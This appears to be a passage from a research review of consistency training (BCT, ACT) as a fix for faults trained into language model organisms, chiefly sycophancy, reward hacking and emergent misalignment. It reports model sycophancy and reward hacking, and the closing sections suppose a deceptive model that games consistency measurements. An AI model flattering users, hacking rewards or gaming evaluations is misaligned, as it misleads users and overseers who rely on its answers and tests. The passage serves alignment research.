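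Africa and Mani use this to explain why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, where BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary assistants whose plain answers were mostly sound, whereas Africa and Mani's model organisms were already systematically sycophantic and their plain answers often contained the fault. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide some support in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without first giving them a fault, and BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching all made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion.

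The explanation is harder to apply to the organisms' own sycophancy training. In the paper's example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the cued prompt adds the user's claim that it is 14. The plain prompt contains no claim to agree with, so even a sycophantic model should calculate the answer, 7. Training the model to give the same answer to the cued prompt should therefore reduce sycophancy.

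How the researchers implemented the methods may have mattered. According to the paper's appendix, both BCT and ACT matched the ends of the two prompts, and BCT compared next-token probabilities there instead of copying a written response. The two prompts in the example end differently, and Irpan and colleagues had found that when they matched positions holding different words, models' behaviour diverged. This might also explain the low MMLU scores.

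The emergent misalignment result fits better. Africa and Mani trained emergent misalignment into the model using prompts in which the user says "I'm willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns". BCT and ACT then trained the model to behave on those prompts as it did without that sentence. Some of the recklessness the model had learned probably depended on the sentence, which would make its answers without it a better target.

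### Faults that appear only under certain prompts

BCT can work very well when the plain answers are clearly sound. In the inoculation-prompting experiment by Gautam and colleagues, the three models trained on dangerous sports advice gave harmful answers almost only when given the instruction that described the flaw, and BCT cut those answers by 96–100%.

The training took only one pass through the data. Dropping the responses that a judge had rated poorly left about 126 of 200 and made little difference. Gautam and colleagues also continued training on 200 ordinary instruction-following examples. That only partly reduced the harmful answers, so further training alone doesn't explain the result.

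They repeated the experiment with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. After BCT, an average of at most 2% of the three models' answers were harmful on each dataset when the original instruction was present. They also tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases of the instruction and roles that only hinted at the bad behaviour, such as an extreme-sports professional told to skip the disclaimers. After training on the sports data, none of the paraphrases or roles produced harmful answers more than 3% of the time. Except for one prompt that told the model to be malicious and evil, no prompt exceeded 4% after training on the medical data or 2% after training on the financial data.

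These models started with a fault, just as Africa and Mani's did, but inoculation prompting had confined it to one kind of prompt, so BCT could spread the good behaviour from other prompts to that one. A developer can check for this in advance by measuring the fault separately on plain and cued prompts. A model trained to answer as if an instruction were absent might also learn to ignore useful instructions, which the tests of harmful answers don't measure.

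Ordinary assistants can also get worse in ways their training didn't target. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm under repeated rejection, BCT raised its agreement with users' political views from 76.0% to 87.7%, which a developer who measured only calmness would have missed. The methods that match internal activations raised it to about 85%. Training on ordinary instruction data raised it to 87.4%, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the increase.

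### What earlier preference training protects

Most assistants have already learned from human preference labels, and this may protect them. Africa and Mani compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to predict text before they trained in the fault, with its Instruct version, which Meta had tuned as an assistant. Averaged over the five methods of generating training data, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model and fell by 0.2 in the Instruct model. In the paper's main text, this comparison covers both the 8B and 70B pairs, but in the detailed results these two figures are for the 8B pair alone.

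Earlier tuning made little difference to the other faults. Reward hacking, for instance, fell by 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the Instruct model.

The base model's result also accounts for nearly all of the average increase in sycophancy. The five methods raised sycophancy by about 4.1 points on average across five models, or 20.5 points when the models' averages are added. The two Llama models contribute 19.6 of those points, leaving an average of only 0.3 for each of the other three. Two of those three, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also appear to be base models, so they should have shown large increases too if a lack of preference training were enough to cause them.

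Sycophancy may also have had less room to increase in the Instruct model. The organisms' sycophancy rates averaged 77.6% before consistency training but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, and any that already endorsed nearly every wrong answer could hardly get worse.

Even if tuning protects a model, the protection may come from the fine-tuning that precedes preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

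One of their models, Tülu 3 8B, was trained from a Llama 3.1 base model. The base model dropped correct answers under pressure from the user 59.0% of the time. That rate fell to 50.9% after fine-tuning and 45.1% after preference training, but the share of replies that echoed the user's opinions rose from 72.1% to 84.8% and then 92.0%. The mathematical test in Africa and Mani's study is closer to the first measure, so fine-tuning and preference training may both have helped there. Preference training doesn't protect against every kind of sycophancy.

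To avoid preference labels entirely, a developer would have to apply consistency training to a model without this earlier tuning. Africa and Mani note that people increasingly build custom models from base models, where consistency training might come before any human feedback. They advise first removing coherent faults such as sycophancy, through supervised or preference training. Supervised training could use correct answers instead of preference labels, as Wei and colleagues did with their synthetic claims. Either way, the model must learn the good behaviour before consistency training can spread it.

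### Larger models and testing afterwards

The results changed with model size. In ten runs with the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking never fell and rose by 23.0 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points on average, and spurious correlation fell in nine. Sycophancy fell in four but rose by 8.2 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is more stable in larger models because they do it more coherently. If so, a fault that is brittle in a small model may be coherent in a larger one, and tests on the small model could predict the wrong direction of change. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory because each combination of model, fault and method had only one run.

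The faults were also artificial. A model that learned sycophancy from 20 arithmetic examples may respond differently from one that developed it gradually during ordinary training. Language models judged many of the answers, and their errors could have affected the measurements. The study didn't test models that deceive people in pursuit of a goal, a fault that Africa and Mani expect to be coherent. Such a model might also learn to game the consistency measurements.

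Their main practical advice is to test for harmful behaviour after consistency training as well as before, especially when moving to a model of a different size. They also warn against assuming that sampling more candidate answers makes the training safer.

Tests that cover only the fault used in training can give false reassurance. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, every training cue came before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence on either model, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more often than before. They also tested cues that pointed to the right answer, which the original BCT tests had left out. On questions the models got wrong without a cue, correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

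Consistency training also left the underlying mechanism in place. Gupta and colleagues had identified a few attention heads through which a cue influences the answer. After training, resetting those heads to their values on the plain prompt corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.
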